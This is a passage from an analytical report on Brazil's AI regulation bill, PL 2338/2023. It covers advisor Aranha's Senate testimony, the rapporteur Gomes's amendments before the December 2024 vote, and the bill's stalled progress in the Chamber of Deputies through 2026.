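In both speeches, Aranha pointed to the international debate to show that Brazil was not acting alone. In October 2023 she had just returned from a regional meeting on AI in Chile. She mentioned the G7's work on generative AI, a coming British summit on the most advanced systems, and the UN advisory body, which was due to start that day. She said governments had largely stood back from the first wave of digitalisation and did not want to do so again. In June 2024, after visiting Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands and Singapore within a few weeks, she reported that AI was at the centre of every country's agenda.

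This shows that Brazil had good reason to discuss regulation, but not that it should choose this bill. Vainzof also looked abroad but drew the opposite conclusion, because Britain was relying on existing regulators and the United States on an executive order to its departments. Aranha acknowledged that countries were discussing regulation at different levels.

The UN advisory body had not finished its work when she spoke in June. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out that September with seven recommendations:

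- an independent international scientific panel on AI;
- a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year;
- an exchange for technical standards;
- a network to develop countries' skills and capacity;
- a global fund for AI;
- a global framework for training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being.

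All seven recommendations concern cooperation between countries. None is for a government to pass an AI law, let alone one with risk tiers and a right to an explanation. The report supports Aranha on more general points. It says that AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone", that human rights must be at the centre of its governance, and that national governments will be crucial. It also criticises the reliance on voluntary compliance, which fits her case for binding rules. But it warns that national rules apply only within a country's borders, while a few companies develop systems that people use everywhere.

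Aranha also may not agree with everything in the report. The body's members served in a personal capacity, and the text records a majority consensus that did not require anyone to endorse every point.

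## What did the Senate pass, and how far did it match what Aranha defended?

The Senate kept the mix of risk tiers and individual rights that Aranha had defended, but it limited several of the rights to high-risk systems. Its plan for supervising AI was closer to what she wanted.

Aranha last addressed the senators on 3 December 2024, a week before the vote, at a human rights committee hearing chaired by Paulo Paim of the Workers' Party. The transcript of the hearing, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), lists her as a special adviser in the Presidency, but she gave her own opinions and told the committee that she came from civil society. She did not name PL 2338/2023 or discuss any of its articles.

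### Aranha's testimony a week before the vote

Aranha's main argument was that AI changes the basis for institutions' decisions about people. Under an older credit rule, someone who has not paid a bill cannot borrow, and they know what to do about it. A statistical system may refuse someone a loan because of where they live. She said that removing skin colour from the data does not prevent racial discrimination, because postcodes and other details still reveal a lot about race.

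An applicant refused in this way cannot change the result by behaving differently, because the system assesses them as a member of a group, and they may not know which one. Aranha added that Brazilian lenders all consult the same credit bureaus, SPC and Serasa. One wrong record could therefore lead every lender to refuse someone who has lost their job and wants a loan for a car to drive for Uber. She said people need at least the right to an explanation and the right to contest the decision.

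Aranha drew too sharp a contrast between causes and correlations, since lenders also use unpaid bills to predict what a borrower will do next. The difference is that the borrower knows about the unpaid bill and can settle it, which is a good reason to require explanations.

Her example from criminal law has a similar problem. She said that the Penal Code of 1940 had stopped courts from considering a person's social surroundings at sentencing, but Article 59 still requires judges to consider the offender's social conduct and personality. A defendant can at least read the judge's reasons and appeal, which may be impossible if an opaque AI system makes the assessment.

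Aranha also argued that AI came from a few companies that already had enormous amounts of data and computing power and designed it to suit their own interests. She rejected the view that it was a natural stage of technical progress. She mentioned American farmers who cannot easily change AI suppliers because their farms' data are locked in the supplier's system. She wanted democratic control over what AI is for before people and businesses come to depend on such systems, because they then become very hard to change, as happened with social networks.

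She complained that no legislation dealt with interoperability, which would let people use their data across competing services. She exaggerated, since the LGPD already gives people the right to transfer their personal data to another supplier. But that right would not help a farmer transfer data about soil or machinery.

In another example, Aranha noticed that a newspaper credited the samba "Aquarela Brasileira" to Martinho da Vila, who had recorded it, instead of its composer, Silas de Oliveira. She found the same mistake in an AI-generated answer on Google and in at least 30 newspapers. She feared that developers would train new models on those articles and that the composer's name would gradually disappear.

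She said generative AI was wrong 30% of the time, but gave no source for the figure. She also said it could not reason. This claim was already doubtful, because that September OpenAI had released a model trained to reason step by step.

In her closing remarks, she contrasted software that predicts earthquakes, which uses objective measurements, with software that predicts crime, which uses police reports. Those reports leave out most white-collar crime, she said, so the software sends more police to poor neighbourhoods they already watch closely. She did not think AI was suitable for solving problems in criminal justice.

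She also said that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had appeared on her computer at the presidential palace without her choosing it. She worried about what a foreign company could learn from the documents and meetings of people doing strategic work for the state. The 2023 bill would have given her a right to know that she was dealing with AI, but no general right to refuse it.

### The last changes before the vote

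The CTIA had planned to vote on the day of the hearing but postponed the vote until 5 December. By then, its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had made two more rounds of changes.

Gomes presented the first on 28 November (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). The 2023 bill required a preliminary risk assessment for every system. He made it a voluntary good practice, with incentives for companies that carry it out.

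He also removed large-scale use from the criteria for high risk, because developers train most AI systems on large volumes of data. Other changes exempted research and testing before a product's release, except tests in real conditions, and dropped the requirement that companies designate an internal officer.

The second round dealt mainly with online content. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for 5 December, Gomes took AI systems used by internet applications off the high-risk list. He also deleted risks to the integrity of information, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for adding new uses. He said the earlier wording was too generic and that nobody should be able to use the law to restrict freedom of expression.

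Senator Marcos Rogério, who had proposed some of these deletions, asked who would decide which information was reliable and feared the government would end up with a "ministry of truth". Senator Humberto Costa thought this confused two issues. He said that someone who pays an AI service to write an article should be able to expect accurate information, whatever the rules on spreading false news.

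The committee approved the text by a symbolic vote, in which the chair asks those in favour to stay as they are and nobody records individual votes. It also approved requests from two Workers' Party senators, Randolfe Rodrigues and Rogério Carvalho, for urgent treatment of the text.

The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December, also by a symbolic vote. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for that day show that artists had come to watch, including the singers Paula Fernandes and Marina Sena and the actor Paulo Betti. Rodrigues welcomed them and praised the bill's protection of copyright.

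### How the texts compare

The table compares the bill of May 2023 with what Aranha said in her three statements and with the Senate's text.

| Subject | 2023 bill | Aranha's stated position | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of rights | Six rights for people affected by any AI system, some of them only when the effects are serious | Rights apply at every level of risk, with duties that grow with the impact | Information, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone; explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems |
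| Human review | For decisions with relevant legal effects or a significant impact | Mentioned it as a right that Europeans already had | For high-risk systems, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology |
| High-risk uses | Fourteen purposes, to which the authority could add | Seemed willing to remove credit scoring if lenders had to check it for discrimination | An open list, to which regulators can add if they give reasons |
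| Impact assessments | Preliminary assessment of every system; full assessment of high-risk ones | Lenders and credit bureaus should assess their scoring algorithms | Preliminary assessment voluntary; fuller assessment of high-risk systems kept, with fewer requirements |
| Workers | No separate chapter, but hiring and managing workers is high risk | Platforms' rules should be transparent and workers should know their pay for a job | Hiring and managing workers still high risk; general guidelines for public policy |
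| Copyright | An exception for text and data mining by certain institutions | Harm to authors was urgent; no stated view on the clauses | Developers must disclose the protected works they use; rights holders can refuse permission or seek payment |
| Supervision | One central authority, chosen by the executive, coordinating with sector regulators | A general law, with detailed sector rules and self-regulation | The SIA, in which the ANPD coordinates and sector regulators supervise their own fields |

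The first row shows the largest departure from Aranha's position. In October 2023 she defended giving people the same rights whatever the system's risk. The Senate accepted much of the opposing argument and divided rights by risk, in a way closer to the EU's AI Act. Under the Senate's text, someone refused a loan because of their postcode could demand an explanation only if the lender's system counted as high risk.

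Gomes still described the text as more than a risk-based law, because it kept a uniform minimum of rights and general duties. That holds for the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the digital-rights coalition, told the hearing on 3 December that the text still covered indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination was Aranha's main concern about bias, and the text addressed it better than it did her demand for explanations.

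Because the preliminary assessment is voluntary, the narrower rights are riskier for the people affected. Under the Senate's text, a company that has never assessed its system could tell an applicant that the system is not high risk and refuse to explain its decision. The applicant would then have to dispute the classification before learning anything about the decision.

The Senate moved closer to Aranha's position on crime prediction. Its text bans systems that use people's personality traits or past behaviour to assess the risk that they will commit a crime. The 2023 bill had only listed such assessments as high risk. But the ban might not cover her example, because police can use software to decide which neighbourhoods to go to without assessing anyone who lives there.

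The Senate text matches Aranha's position most closely on supervision. She had wanted each sector to develop its own rules under a general law. Gomes said that the SIA would build on existing regulators and that the ANPD would regulate directly only where an economic activity had no regulator of its own. He added that the ANPD would need investment and reorganisation. The text also requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating, which partly addresses the fear that it would quickly become obsolete.

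In neither of his two presentations did Gomes mention Aranha's proposal on credit scoring.

### Did the Senate weaken the bill?

Renan Kalil, a labour prosecutor, told the hearing that Gomes had reduced workers' protections. Article 56 of an earlier draft listed workers' rights, including human review of automated decisions that affect them. The text of 28 November cut the list to three items, in Article 58, and removed the right to human review. Kalil said that platform drivers and couriers often have to go to court to find out why a company has suspended them.

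This was close to the example Aranha had used in 2023, but she did not return to it when she spoke later that morning. Costa raised it in the CTIA two days later. He warned that companies would soon let machines handle hiring and dismissal, and he called human review of those decisions elementary. Gomes still rejected the remaining amendments on workers. He said the text offered minimum guarantees and the executive branch was the right place to develop the policy further.

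The change left workers with less protection than Kalil wanted, but the general right to human review can still apply to decisions about hiring, performance and dismissal because these remain on the high-risk list. A separate right for workers would have been clearer, and it would not have depended on whether a platform's system falls within that list.

Guedes criticised the bill more broadly. She called the text of 28 November the necessary minimum and a positive first step, but said the bill had lost something with each new report, which she blamed on lobbying by large technology companies and industry. Admirson Medeiros, who represented the National Human Rights Council, thought the latest version was a serious step backwards. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, backed the text despite the setbacks.

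How much the bill lost depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The commission of jurists had not put recommendation systems on its high-risk list or written a chapter on workers, so in those areas Gomes was removing additions that the CTIA had made to the 2023 bill. But making the preliminary assessment voluntary and narrowing the right to an explanation weakened the commission's own proposals. On copyright, the Senate went further than the commission, which had written an exception for data mining but no duty to disclose the works used.

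In June 2024, industry argued against assessing every system, involving humans in too many decisions and creating vague rights. Gomes accepted part of this case. He said he had loosened the rules on assessments considerably to respect and encourage economic freedom.

However, he rejected some of what industry wanted. He kept the high-risk list open because a fixed list would become outdated and unfairly favor companies whose risky uses it left out. He also refused to give business confederations seats in the SIA, which he described as a way for public bodies to coordinate.

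On 5 December Gomes thanked organisations that had supported his work and the published text, including the banking federation Febraban, the industry bodies CNI and Fiesp, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. The coalition's support is compatible with Guedes's criticism, because an organisation can prefer a weakened bill to no law.

Aranha came closest to criticising the changes just after Medeiros complained about the new version. She asked to speak again and said that company lobbying was so strong in Congress, the courts and the executive that civil society struggled to find room for its demands. She asked Paim for his support. The timing suggests that she shared some of Medeiros's concern, but she did not identify any change she opposed.

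Senator Chico Rodrigues told the CTIA that Lula's government needed to deliver the bill, and Gomes thanked officials from all the ministries for their help. This is good evidence that the government wanted the bill to pass, but Aranha's position in that government does not show that she agreed with every compromise. She made all three of her main statements to the Senate before the changes of 5 December, so they do not show whether she accepted the final text.

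### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. The Chamber set up a special committee to examine it, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressistas party (PP), as rapporteur. Gomes had expected the deputies to change the text, which would send it back to the Senate for a final decision.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta wanted talks with the Senate before the bill moved forward. Ribeiro was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*.

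The Senate's text already encouraged investment in data centres, and Ribeiro wanted Congress to prioritise a separate bill with further incentives. Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that Ribeiro ruled out adding those incentives to the AI bill.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) noted that companies would have no general AI law in the meantime but would still have to follow the electoral court's strict requirements for the campaign. Aranha was by then a member of that court.

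Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). By early December there was no news of a vote.

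The Chamber did pass a different technology bill at that time and sent it to the Senate. The bill aims to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products, as Vilanova (2026) reported on 3 December in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*. It addresses the concentration of economic power, which Aranha had criticised two years earlier, more directly than the AI bill does.
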